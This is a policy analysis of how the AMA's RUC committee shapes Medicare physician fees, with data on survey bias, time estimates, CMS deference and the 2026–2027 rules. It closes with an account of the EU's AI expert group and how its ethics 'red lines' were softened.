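Suppose that the correct value of a service is 100. A neutral adviser who knows little about medicine gets it right on average, but the estimates scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. A committee of doctors is 10 too high on average, but its estimates have a standard deviation of only 12. (These numbers are invented.)

| Source of the estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
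|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 0 | 20 | 0 + 400 = 400 |
| Committee of doctors | 10 | 12 | 100 + 144 = 244 |

By this measure Medicare should prefer the committee, but it treats each service separately, and doctors are paid for many services. Random errors tend to cancel out across services, but a bias in the same direction doesn't. If a specialty performs 100 services equally often and the random errors are independent, the neutral adviser's average error across all 100 has a standard deviation of 2, giving a mean squared error of 4. The committee's average error still has a mean of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.2, giving a mean squared error of about 101. The committee therefore sets the specialty's income much less accurately than the neutral adviser, even though it prices each service more accurately.

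The sum also doesn't show that the cost falls most heavily on the doctors with the fewest allies on the committee. Medicare might reasonably accept a biased estimate if that were the only way to get a precise one, but it would first need to know how good the committee's information is.

### The surveys behind the values

Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, to examine the RUC's process. For its report, *Medicare Physician Payment Rates* (2015), GAO's auditors attended a meeting, interviewed staff and reviewed the surveys for 231 services that the RUC had sent to CMS for 2015.

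The median response rate was 2.2%, and the median number of respondents was 52. The answers about intensity came from even fewer people, a median of 18, because the RUC reported them only for respondents who had picked the most common reference service.

Most surveys included at least one respondent who hadn't performed the service in the past year. The answers also varied widely. In half of the surveys, the 25th percentile for the work value was at least 16% below the median, so the choice between them could change the fee a lot.

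The RUC sets its own minimum number of survey responses: 30 for most services, 50 for those that Medicare patients receive at least 100,000 times a year, and 75 for those they receive at least a million times. GAO found that 23 of the 231 surveys fell short. The RUC made its recommendation temporary and immediately ordered a new survey in only two of these cases. In another three, it made a temporary recommendation and asked for the billing code to be revised before a new survey.

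A low response rate makes it impossible to tell whether those who replied resemble those who didn't, though it doesn't prove that the answers are too high. One RUC member told GAO that physicians' bias had most likely inflated the societies' proposals. The RUC's staff replied that the survey is only a starting point and that the committee often recommends the 25th percentile or less. The committee had recommended a value below the 25th percentile for 11 of the 23 surveys that fell short.

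This is a real check, but it relies on members' judgement of how one service compares with others. If the values for those other services are wrong, a new value consistent with them will be wrong too. GAO called the RUC the only comprehensive source of information on physicians' work, but was not convinced that such comparisons could produce accurate values without other reliable data.

### Assumed and observed times

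Time is the easiest part of a doctor's work to check. *Why the Medicare physician fee schedule misvalues fee levels* (Skopec and Berenson, 2025) lists some of the worst time discrepancies.

| Service | Time the RUC assumes | Time observers found |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | About 65 minutes (75 before 2016) | About 30 minutes |
| Interpreting an electrocardiogram | 6 minutes | Under 15 seconds |
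| Freezing warts | 23 minutes | Seconds |
| Freezing actinic keratoses (sun-damaged patches of skin) | 29 minutes | Seconds |

These services are common. Medicare approved about $1 billion in charges for interpreting electrocardiograms, and more than $1 billion for the two freezing treatments together in 2023. Colonoscopies account for nearly $700 million.

The comparisons may not measure exactly the same thing. The RUC's surveys also ask about time before and after a procedure, which somebody timing only the procedure would miss. That could explain much of the gap for colonoscopies, but it is less likely to explain the gap between 15 seconds and six minutes for an electrocardiogram.

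Skopec and Berenson also cite research that CMS commissioned from the Urban Institute, a think tank. They say the research, which used direct observation and electronic health records, found systematic overestimates of the time procedures take. Both work at the Urban Institute, and Berenson co-authored the research, so their article does not independently confirm its findings.

The largest comparison for surgery, however, found that many of the RUC's operating times were badly wrong but were as likely to be too short as too long. *Accuracy of Valuations of Surgical Procedures in the Medicare Fee Schedule* (Chan, Huynh and Studdert, 2019) compared the RUC's times with those in a national registry of surgical cases. It covered 293 common operations, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Examining the accuracy of Medicare payments to physicians*.

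Two smaller studies found errors in opposite directions, though neither can outweigh a registry covering hundreds of operations. Becker's Spine Review reports that researchers in Boston examined time stamps from two academic hospitals and found that Medicare's times were 18% too long for hip replacements and 23% too long for knee replacements. Hodges, Gordillo and colleagues (2025), in *Current Relative Value Scale Methodology Underestimates Perioperative Workload in Hip Arthroscopy*, concluded that the RUC allowed too little time for the tasks before and after keyhole surgery on the hip. They relied on a single surgeon, who recorded the times personally.

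The evidence that times are inflated is therefore strong for some minor procedures and for interpreting tests, but not for operations in general. CMS still gave overestimated times as one reason for its 2.5% cut in 2026, which also applied to most operations. Surgeons object in *Doing more for less* (2026) that hernia repairs have become more complex and take as long as ever.

Inflated times do harm only when the inflation is larger for some services than for others. If the RUC overstated every service by 20%, budget neutrality would lower the conversion factor and leave each fee where it was. But when electrocardiograms are overstated 24 times over and hip replacements by 18%, money moves towards the services with the largest errors. A stopwatch cannot measure intensity, the other part of the work value, but CMS asked RAND, a research organisation, to try to check whole work values. Wynn,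 Burgette and colleagues (2015), in *Development of a Model for the Validation of Work Relative Value Units*, tested whether a statistical model could predict them from external data.

### Why wrong values last

In CMS's first two reviews with the RUC's help, the committee recommended lower values for 10.6% and then 3.6% of the services it examined, although doctors usually get faster at a procedure with practice. It has cut far more since it began searching for wrong values in 2006. But Skopec and Berenson calculate that about 70% of the money redistributed by this search came from practice expense, not physicians' work.

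They blame the RUC's method. When the RUC suspects that a value is wrong, the specialty that performs the service usually surveys its members again. The questionnaire shows the current value, which may keep the answers close to it. In 2018 the insurer Anthem nominated seven services as overvalued, citing data from CMS-funded research. CMS passed the list to the RUC, which reaffirmed the work values and recommended no significant changes.

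Congress had already tried a financial penalty. It told CMS to cut payments for overvalued services by an amount equal to 1% of physician spending in 2016 and 0.5% in each of the next two years. Any shortfall would come out of every doctor's fees. The reductions came to 0.23%, 0.32% and 0.41%, and missing the targets cost doctors about $2 billion over the three years.

The penalty gave members one more reason to question other specialties' values, but they were reluctant to do so. One member, speaking anonymously, said that criticising another society's values "would invite retaliation and scrutiny of the codes their members use". This is one person's account, but it would explain why a committee of rivals left so many generous values alone. Chan and Dickstein compared proposals with one another and not with the true amount of work, so their method couldn't detect such an arrangement if it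 benefited all procedures equally.

### Visits that surgeons didn't make

Medicare generally pays a surgeon a single sum for an operation and the follow-up care over the next 10 or 90 days. The sum covers an assumed number of visits, which also draws on the specialties' surveys. Medicare pays for these visits even if they don't take place.

Auditors' reviews suggested that surgeons were making fewer visits than CMS assumed, and CMS planned to change the bundled payments. Surgeons lobbied against the plan. Congress prohibited it in 2015 and told CMS to collect data on the visits instead, according to RAND's *Payment for Services Rendered*. RAND then found that surgeons mostly did not provide the post-operative care Medicare was paying them for. Removing the payment for missing visits would have saved about $2.6 billion in 2018, according to RAND's *Medicare Surgical Payments Should Be Updated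 to Reflect Postoperative Care* (2020). That was 28% of what Medicare paid for the procedures involved, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Researchers suggest Medicare surgical payments be updated to reflect post-op care*.

Some patients may have received the care from hospital doctors, who bill for it separately. In those cases Medicare paid twice, but the patient lost nothing. The $2.6 billion is therefore an estimate of misdirected payment, not of neglect. It is larger than the $1.9 billion that Chan and Dickstein attribute to affiliation across all services, and its cause is simpler, because the fee is based on an incorrect count of work that can be checked.

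### Primary care

Critics have long accused the RUC of favouring procedures over office visits, at primary care's expense. The Center for American Progress' *Rethinking the RUC* (2018) calls for a payment system that uses empirical data and ends Medicare's bias towards procedures.

The AMA saw Chan and Dickstein's work as an answer to such critics. Robeznieks's *Conventional wisdom on criticism of RUC needs rethinking*, an article on the AMA's website, describes the bias as slight and says it brings Medicare better-informed advice and may even help primary care. The article accurately reports that internists and family doctors benefit from affiliation and that doubling internal medicine's representation would raise the specialty's revenue by less than 1%. Chan was more guarded, telling SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the analysis was "not a complete vindication" of the committee,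 although he agreed that primary care gains from interests it shares with other specialties.

In one place the article goes too far by quoting, alongside the study's findings, a warning that Medicare would lose the benefit of better information if it corrected for the committee's bias. In the working paper, that warning appears in a footnote about theoretical models. Chan and Dickstein did not observe what happens when Medicare makes such a correction.

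More important, primary care can benefit from affiliation and still be underpaid. Chan and Dickstein measured whether well-connected proposals do better than others, not whether visits as a whole are worth more or less than procedures. They say they left out other possible causes of low visit fees, such as the difficulty of raising the price of a very common service. RAND's work on post-operative visits bears more directly on whether primary care is underpaid. Its model predicts that primary care doctors would gain overall if Medicare stopped paying for the missing visits.

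Prices also depend on how often the RUC reviews visits. GAO found that visits and similar services made up 1% of the RUC's recommendations between 2011 and 2015, the same as their share of all services. But they accounted for 43% of Medicare's spending on physicians, while the few that the RUC reviewed made up only 2% of spending on the services it considered. When the RUC did review existing visit services, it was more likely to recommend an increase than for any other category, and it told GAO that it had recommended substantial increases for primary care every time. Its most recent extensive reviews of visits had been in 1997 and 2007.

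The next large revaluation took effect in 2021, when Medicare raised the values of office visits on the RUC's recommendation. This increase is the best evidence against the idea that specialists on the committee always vote against primary care. It also fits Chan and Dickstein's theory, since most members' specialties bill for office visits too. The increase suggests either that visits had become more demanding or that Medicare had been underpaying for them, possibly for years. If Medicare had been underpaying, the committee hurt primary care less by rejecting its claims than by considering them so rarely.

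Medicare has probably paid too little for visits relative to many procedures. This seems to be due more to poor data and slow correction than to the number of primary care seats on the committee.

### Effects on careers and total spending

Skopec and Berenson think the RUC's process probably costs more than it saves, through unnecessary treatment and shortages in primary care and mental health. They mention a forecast that the United States could be short as many as 40,000 primary care doctors by 2036, but they don't estimate how much of that shortage, or of total spending, is due to the RUC.

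Each step in the argument is plausible. Chan and Dickstein cite research, including a study of caesarean births, in which fees affected doctors' choice of treatment, and other work linking expected income to the choice of specialty. But their own calculations hold the number of services fixed, so they show who would gain or lose from different prices, not how the amount of treatment would change. Students also consider things other than income when they choose a specialty.

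The effect on total spending is especially uncertain, because under budget neutrality an inflated value doesn't directly add to Medicare's total. Spending rises if doctors respond by performing more of the overpaid service without cutting back on other services, or if private insurers, which have no such rule, copy the increases but not the offsetting cuts.

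## How far Medicare defers to the committee

CMS usually adopts the RUC's numbers, so the committee's errors affect doctors' fees. But CMS is legally free to choose its own value for any service, and every year it overrules the committee on some.

### Counting agreement

By an early AMA tally, Medicare had accepted more than 94% of some 7,000 recommendations. CMS agreed with 87.4% of the committee's recommendations between 1994 and 2010, according to *In Setting Doctors' Medicare Fees* by Miriam Laugesen, Roy Wada and Eric Chen (2012). GAO auditors who examined the RUC's surveys in 2015 also found that CMS accepted the committee's advice in most cases.

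The recent figures are similar. For 2026, CMS accepted 91% of the recommendations on new, revised and possibly misvalued codes, according to the AMA's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025). For 2027, it proposed to accept 88%, according to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

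The rates vary partly because people count at different times. Between the July proposal and the final rule, the societies submit comments to try to win back what they lost. The AMA credits such comments with persuading CMS to accept more of the values for 2026. The 88% for 2027 is a July figure, so the final one may well be higher. The rates also depend on the years covered, since Congress told CMS in 2010 to look harder for wrong values. It is less clear why the AMA's early tally exceeds Laugesen's. A count will be higher if it includes recommendations to keep an old value, which CMS can accept without doing anything.

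All these figures give a rarely billed code the same weight as a common one, so CMS could accept 90% of the recommendations and still overrule the committee on most of the money. They also leave out any change CMS makes after accepting a value. The left atrial appendage procedure would count as an agreement, although CMS adopted the RUC's value and then made a further cut of its own.

However, an acceptance rate covers only the services brought before the committee. When the RUC leaves an inflated value alone for 15 years, CMS usually does the same, and nobody counts that as deference. The committee can also avoid rejection by recommending what it expects CMS to accept.

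### Why CMS defers

CMS has few people to do this work and little data of its own. The societies' surveys and the committee's reviews cost Medicare nothing. The committee gives CMS a number and a justification for it. If CMS rejects that number, it has to find another and defend it against the doctors who know the service best.

CMS also has to do this every year by a fixed date. For 2027, the codes under review included biofeedback, which uses sensors to help patients learn to control their muscles. The societies surveyed their members in autumn 2025, the RUC considered the results in January 2026, and CMS published its proposal in July. Comments closed on September 14. CMS then had 51 days to read them and finish the rule, which was more than 1,150 pages long in its proposed version.

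GAO found in 2015 that CMS had no database showing when it had last valued each service, and that it did not document how it reviewed particular recommendations. CMS officials acknowledged that they relied heavily on the RUC. Congress had given CMS $2 million a year, starting in 2014, to collect its own information on physicians' services, but GAO found that it had no plan for spending the money.

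Medicare doesn't get better data by refusing the profession's. The AMA hired the research firm Mathematica to survey what it costs to run a medical practice. Interviews and pilot surveys began in 2020, but the pandemic delayed the main survey until 2023. It ended in September 2024 with usable answers from 380 practices, a response rate of 6.8%. CMS declined to use the results for 2026, partly because of the low response rate. That was a reasonable objection, but the previous survey dated from 2007 and 2008.

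### Twelve hundredths of a unit

When CMS refuses a RUC recommendation, it can propose its own value, as it did in one disagreement over the 2027 values. A urologist taking samples from a suspicious spot in the prostate can combine an earlier scan with live ultrasound to guide the needle. A new add-on code pays for each additional spot. The American Urological Association's *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* reports that the RUC recommended 0.80 work units for the code and CMS proposed 0.68.

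The societies' survey had found that the extra work took six minutes. CMS compared this with a related biopsy add-on that takes 35 minutes and has a value of 1.80. Dividing units by minutes gives a rough measure of intensity:

| Biopsy add-on | Minutes | Work units | Units per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code, RUC's value | 6 | 0.80 | 0.133 |
| New code, CMS's proposed value | 6 | 0.68 | 0.113 |
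| Related existing code | 35 | 1.80 | 0.051 |

The RUC's value implied that the new service was nearly three times as intense as the existing one. CMS also searched the RUC's database and found no comparable add-on that took so little time and had such a high value. It agreed that the work was difficult and intense, but thought 0.80 was too high compared with the rest of the scale.

CMS arrived at 0.68 through a "crosswalk", borrowing the value of a service it considered comparable rather than calculating one from the six minutes. That service was an injection that lets a cardiologist see the aorta during a heart procedure. The borrowed value still makes the new biopsy code more than twice as intense as the existing one. At the existing code's intensity, six minutes would be worth only 0.31 units.

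The difference between 0.80 and 0.68 is about $4 per spot at the 2027 conversion factor. CMS accepted the RUC's values for the nine existing codes in the same family, so by a simple count it agreed with the RUC on 90% of the family. Its one objection was a modest one, that a single value didn't fit the others. Comparing values this way is good for catching an outlier, but it has the same weakness as the RUC's own comparisons.

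### The Georgia doctors' lawsuit

Six primary care doctors in Georgia sued in 2011 to end this arrangement, or at least open it up. In *Fischer v. Berwick*, they argued that CMS relied on the RUC so heavily that the committee had become a federal advisory committee in all but name. If so, the Federal Advisory Committee Act required the RUC to balance its membership and open its meetings.

A federal district court in Maryland dismissed the case in 2012, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2013. Neither court decided whether the RUC was an advisory committee. The Medicare statute bars courts from reviewing how the government determines relative values. The doctors said they were challenging the process rather than any particular value, but the district court held that the bar covered the process too.

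The doctors might have lost anyway, given how narrowly the Supreme Court had read the Act in the bar association case. But they lost on a broader ground, which leaves doctors and patients almost no way to challenge a relative value in court, whether CMS copied it from the committee or set it independently. Any check on the values therefore had to come mainly from Congress or CMS itself.

### The 2.5% cut

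Before the lawsuit, Congress had already required CMS, in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, to look for misvalued services and to set up a process for validating values. The search was to focus on the services growing fastest and those that nobody had reviewed since the Harvard study. Further laws added more categories, the money for data collection and the savings targets that CMS later missed. CMS kept sending suspect services to the RUC throughout.

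CMS bypassed the committee when it made the efficiency adjustment of 2026. It cut the work values of 91% of physicians' services by 2.5%, along with the time it assumes for the procedure itself. (CMS also accepted 91% of the RUC's recommendations that year, but the two figures are unrelated.) CMS exempted maternity care, services on Medicare's telehealth list, codes new in 2026 and services that Medicare pays for by time, such as office visits, from the cut. It plans to make such an adjustment every three years, so the next is due in 2029.

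CMS argued that doctors get faster at procedures while the values stay the same. In its fact sheet, it also complained that the existing process depended on surveys with low response rates, answered by doctors whose pay was at stake. In a statement quoted in Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation*, CMS pointed out that auditors and researchers had long said Medicare overvalued some procedures and undervalued time-intensive care.

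CMS calculated the 2.5% by adding up the last five years' productivity deductions in Medicare's index of what it costs to run a medical practice. Those deductions are based on productivity growth across the whole economy, not on any measurement of doctors' work. The AMA questions whether economy-wide productivity is the right measure for doctors, and says that outsiders can hardly reproduce the figure because the government keeps revising the underlying data.

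The AMA also thinks the deduction is unfair because hospitals have productivity growth subtracted from an annual increase for inflation, while doctors don't get such an increase. The objection is weaker because budget neutrality keeps the money in the fee schedule and moves it to other services. Together with the RUC's own corrections, the deduction raised the conversion factor by 0.49%.

CMS's treatment of services that the RUC had just examined is harder to defend. CMS exempted new codes after the AMA objected, but it applied the cut to existing services that the societies had surveyed within the past year. For the left atrial appendage procedure, CMS accepted a 27% reduction that followed a 2024 survey, then deducted another 2.5% for efficiency gains that the survey should already have captured.

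### What a uniform cut can repair

The adjustment changes fees only because it exempts some services, mostly visits. Under budget neutrality, a cut to every value would have left fees unchanged. Since work makes up about half of the average fee, a typical procedure loses around 1.3% directly and gets 0.5% back through the conversion factor, while a visit just gains the 0.5%. According to the AMA, most specialties lose about 1% overall, but family doctors and psychiatrists largely avoid the cut.

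That helps if the problem is that procedures in general are overvalued relative to visits. It does nothing about errors among the procedures themselves. Suppose that three services all deserve 10 units, but one of the two procedures has a value of 12. (The numbers are invented, and each round of cuts is 2.5%.)

| Service | Correct value | Value before | After one cut | After seven cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
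| Overvalued procedure | 10 | 12 | 11.70 | 10.05 |
| Accurately valued procedure | 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 8.38 |
| Office visit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Bringing the overvalued procedure back to roughly the right level would take seven rounds, the last in 2044. By then the accurately valued procedure would be valued 16% too low, and the first procedure would still be worth 20% more than the second, as at the start.

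The actual errors vary widely. Taking 2.5% off the six minutes that the RUC assumes for interpreting an electrocardiogram leaves 5.85 minutes for a task that takes seconds. The assumed times for operations are about as likely to be too short as too long, so many of these cuts make an error worse. The cut also leaves in place the bias towards specialties with allies on the committee. Pathologists have few allies there and bill mainly for services that aren't paid by time, so the cut probably lowers some values that were already too low.

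Still, there is a decent argument for a crude cut. CMS didn't need a specialty's cooperation or have to win thousands of arguments about individual codes. Doctors had little reason to report that they had become faster, but a specialty facing a cut every three years has some reason to collect good evidence that its doctors haven't. But this incentive works only if CMS exempts services with good evidence, and so far it has cut recently surveyed services along with the rest.

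Better data would let CMS target its cuts. When it proposed the adjustment, CMS also asked for alternatives to the RUC's surveys, such as measured times. A comment letter from the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) addresses a later request that CMS use empirical data to revalue the work time for two codes used to pay pathologists for examining tissue samples.

### The AMA's billing codes

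In July 2026 CMS went further and asked for alternatives to the billing codes themselves. Diamond and Rowland (2026) reported in *Trump officials seek public input to overhaul Medicare payment system* that officials wanted to send a "strong signal" to outside experts. A White House official called the AMA's position a monopoly and its influence over payment rates a possible conflict of interest. Criticism of the committee comes from both parties. In 2024 the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren described the RUC as secretive and biased towards specialists, and the Republican senator Bill Cassidy has questioned the AMA about its codes and fees.

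The AMA has a financial interest that differs from its members'. Laugesen told Diamond and Rowland that the codes bring it more than $300 million a year in royalties, and that other countries use open-source coding. The AMA earns that money whether surgeons' fees rise or fall, as long as Medicare and everyone else must use its codes. It defends the codes as the product of a rigorous and transparent process that keeps up with medicine.

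A lawsuit also threatens the royalties. In August 2026 the advocacy group PatientRightsAdvocate.org sued over the AMA's copyright, arguing that the public should have free access to codes that the law requires people to use (Parduhn 2026, *Health advocacy group sues AMA to make billing codes public*). If the group wins, the AMA could lose a great deal of income, but no relative value would change, and someone would still have to decide how much more work a hip replacement is than an office visit. The July inquiry is the greater threat to the RUC because, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it, it covers valuation as well as coding.

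CMS doesn't have to wait for a new system, because it can already create its own codes, known as G codes. The AUA saw the number of G codes in the July proposal as a sign that CMS might move away from both the AMA's codes and the RUC. CMS asked for comments on replacing 17 AMA codes for remote patient monitoring with four G codes. The AMA pointed out that the new codes would also have been exempt from the law that limits cuts to an existing code to 19% a year. CMS could therefore make a larger cut at once by giving a service a new code.

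### The final rule for 2027

The final rule of November 4, 2026 was milder than the July proposal. CMS retreated most on its plan to halve the payment for the cheaper service when a patient has an office visit and a procedure on the same day. It believed it was paying twice for some of the work. The AMA replied that the values of the procedures most affected already excluded anything covered by the visit. If so, the cut would remove the same overlap twice. *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay* (Littrell, 2026) describes how the policy changed.

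| Subject | July proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for the cheaper same-day service | 50% | 80% |
| Procedures affected | Those with 0, 10 or 90 days of follow-up included | Those with 0 days only |
| Doctors affected | Any in the same practice | The same doctor, or one of the same specialty in the practice |
| Outside contractors for remote monitoring | No payment from 2027 | No payment from 2029 |
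| Effect of value changes on the conversion factor | +0.53% | −0.12% |
| Conversion factor for most doctors | $32.84 | $32.63 |

In July, CMS expected its changes in values to save money, which would have raised the conversion factor. By November they had a small net cost, probably largely because of the weaker same-day policy. Most of the fall in the conversion factor from its 2026 level is due to the end of a one-year increase from Congress, as KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) explains.

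CMS could not replace the billing codes through the inquiry alone, because it would first have to propose a new system and take comments on it. The final rule still uses AMA codes and even gives some of them a new role. Two existing codes for discussing a patient's wishes about future care now cover only the time of the doctor or other practitioner who bills, and CMS created two G codes for the time other staff spend on these discussions. The values from 2026 did not go back up, because the efficiency adjustment lowered them permanently. KFF reports growing interest among policymakers in broader reform, which Congress may take up in its next session.

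### When CMS uses its own judgement

Even when CMS ignores the RUC, it isn't neutral, as its new payments for primary care show. From 2027, a doctor can add 16% to the fee for an office visit that is part of a continuing relationship with the patient. Doctors in certain accountable care organisations, groups that share in the savings if they keep Medicare's costs down, can add 32%. CMS justified the higher rate by saying that these groups' patients are more complex to care for. But as Littrell notes, the doctors can claim it for anyone they see, including patients with no connection to the group. The higher rate therefore rewards doctors for joining, which may be good policy, but it doesn't measure the work involved in a visit.

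Other choices follow the administration's priorities. CMS said new payments for health coaching and for treating the adverse effects of vaccines supported the Make America Healthy Again initiative of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Some people who want the AMA to have less influence worry about who would gain it. Larry Levitt of KFF told Diamond and Rowland that challenging the medical establishment could improve the health system, but that it came alongside large spending cuts and misinformation.

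CMS also makes mistakes that doctors might have caught. In 2026 it halved part of the allowance for overheads when doctors work in hospitals and similar facilities, reasoning that many no longer keep a separate office. Payments for work in such facilities fell by 7%, and payments elsewhere rose by 4%. In its next proposal, according to the AMA, CMS acknowledged "unintended, but significant" problems and sought to fix one that affected visits to nursing homes.

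The profession keeps much of its influence in any case. The societies that advise the RUC also write comments to CMS, and specialties with the money to run a good survey can usually afford a lobbyist too. The same-day policy shows that comments can work. CMS started at 50%, asked whether 25% might be better and settled on 20%, which looks more like bargaining than measurement. After the final rule, a coalition that included the AMA asked Congress to delay even the 20% figure for a year, according to UrologyWatch's *Business of Urology and Coding Corner*.

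CMS most needs information that doesn't come from the people it pays, and its record of getting it is mixed. For years it has required some surgeons to report their visits after operations. In July 2026 it published relative values recalculated without those visits and asked for ideas on how to correct the payments. In the same proposal, it offered to pause the reporting because doctors found it a burden.

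## The European Commission's expert group on AI, 2018 to 2020

In the EU, the European Commission drafts laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend and pass them. In 2018, three years before it proposed a law on AI, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Almost half of its members came from companies. Like the RUC, the group could only give advice, but the Commission deferred to it far less than CMS defers to the RUC.

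### Mandate and members

The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* asked the group to write ethics guidelines for AI, recommend policies and steer an online forum called the European AI Alliance. The group's advice would not bind the Commission. The call was open for a month and allowed for up to 30 members. About 500 people and organisations applied, and in June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* mentions people from Google, IBM, Bosch, BMW and the bank Santander.

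Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, broke down its membership in slides for a European Parliament event, *AI at the service of society* (2019). The Commission gave figures for the final membership, after some members had left, in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022).

| Sector | Metzinger's count, March 2019 | Commission's count, final membership |
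|---|---|---|
| Companies or industry | 23 | 23 |
| Academia | 19 | 17 |
| Civil society | 10 | 6 |
| Public bodies | – | 4 |
| Total | 52 | 50 |

Neither count lists trade associations separately. In *No red lines*, the journalists Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta add them to the 23 companies and count 26 industry members, half of the group. Metzinger's figures add up to 52 without a category for trade associations, so he probably counted the associations among his ten civil society members. That would leave at most seven seats for consumer groups, unions and civil rights organisations.

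Some companies were represented in more than one way. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and was also represented through DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association with its own seat. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner who answered for the Commission, defended the number of companies by saying that the group's work went well beyond ethics, so the Commission wanted firms of different sizes from different sectors. That is a decent reason for including many companies, but it doesn't explain why there were so few consumer groups. The Commission had already exceeded its own limit by 22 members and could have added more consumer groups.

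Conflict-of-interest rules depended on how a member joined. Anyone who sat in a personal capacity had to file a public declaration covering the past five years of employment, consultancy and research funding, as well as current shareholdings above €10,000 and the interests of close family. People who represented an organisation didn't have to file one. The exemption makes sense for a manager from Airbus, whose interest is obvious, but less sense for a professor who represents a university. The application form sorted organisations by type, not by funder, so a university laboratory funded mainly by companies would still count as academic.

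The group was supposed to decide by consensus. If that failed, it could decide by simple majority, and dissenters could attach their reasons to the document. Industry's 26 members were one short of a majority, but when a group works by consensus, a determined minority can delay any sentence it dislikes.

### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, took on defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held several workshops and drew up a list that, according to Klöver and Fanta, included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

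The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) first made these ideas public in December 2018. By then the section was titled "Critical concerns raised by AI", and a note said that members "did not reach agreement" on how far these uses raised concerns. Much of the wording was already soft. The draft said that citizen scoring endangered people's freedom, "especially" when it broke with fundamental rights, and that people should ideally be able to opt out. It described identifying people without their consent as worrying unless the law clearly justified it, but sometimes desirable, such as to detect fraud. On autonomous weapons, the draft backed the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position, while noting that such weapons could also reduce collateral damage.

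The group received more than 500 comments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, and revised the text over the winter. On March 19, 2019, Metzinger told his audience that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and that industry dominated the guidelines. The final version, published on April 8, no longer contained the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". In it, the group instead asked developers to weigh tensions between principles and document the trade-offs they made.

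Two members blamed industry. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the company representatives had pressed for the term's removal from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, agreed and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, as the leading figure in that effort. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists. In her public statement, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the result as a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group. The three founders of ALLAI, a Dutch AI organisation, were also members and said in *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day* that they were proud of their contribution.

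A second witness makes the account more credible, but both witnesses had lost the argument. Molavi Vasse'i (2019) gives the same account in a law journal article, *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, but relies on Metzinger for it. Häggström (2019), who was not in the group, confirms in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that text he had worked on with Metzinger did not reach the final version. Comparing the published versions doesn't settle the matter either. The list had become one of "concerns" by December, so at least part of the softening happened before outsiders could see the text. Some of the later changes may have been responses to the comments.

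The fight was not simply between industry and everyone else. Bergmann, who helped to write the list, worked for a company, and two academics were the main opponents of a section on long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness or AI that keeps improving itself without supervision. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave if the section stayed. It became a footnote saying that many members thought such risks unrealistic. Dignum and Floridi may just have thought that the section was wrong, though a critic could see industry's influence here too, since Floridi had been willing to advise Google on its ethics board.

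Because the guidelines were voluntary, it is less obvious why companies would have cared about the wording. Metzinger's explanation is "ethics washing", by which he means holding ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. The timetable gives this some support. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of laws for fear of finishing the guidelines late, which gained companies time whether or not anyone had planned it.

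Industry also had a serious argument that strict ethical standards could drive investors and good scientists out of Europe to countries with lower standards. Metzinger conceded this in *Geist aus der Flasche* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021), but he still wanted strict standards and hoped that trustworthy AI would become something Europe could sell.

### The return of the prohibitions

The group's next task was to recommend policies, and Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for the draft. Pachl expected it to be difficult, since DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws. Yet the group asked for a ban on June 26, 2019, eleven weeks after publishing guidelines without red lines.

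The group's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* contained 33 main recommendations. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* listed two of them first among its highlights, a ban on mass scoring of individuals with AI and an end to disproportionate mass surveillance. The group also wanted to require AI systems to disclose that they are not human, according to JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019). In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, the digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed the scoring ban and the call for specific criteria for red lines, but objected that the group's overriding aim was to get as much AI into use as quickly as possible.

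Industry's success with the guidelines was therefore short-lived, at least on scoring. The companies may have objected more to a general principle than to a specific ban. Once a document describes some uses as non-negotiable, critics can try to add more, whereas few European companies would lose money if governments couldn't score their citizens. Pachl may also have had more influence over a text she was helping to draft.

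### What the Commission did with the advice

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a consultation document that set out its ideas for regulating AI. The Commission had written it without the group's direct input and released it before the group had finished, and members had to read about it in the press. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the White Paper ignored most of their detailed proposals and concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

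One of the ignored proposals was for 720 university chairs in AI ethics. It may have been a good idea, but it shows that members from outside industry also had interests of their own. Metzinger represented an association of about 800 universities, which would have gained from the new chairs.

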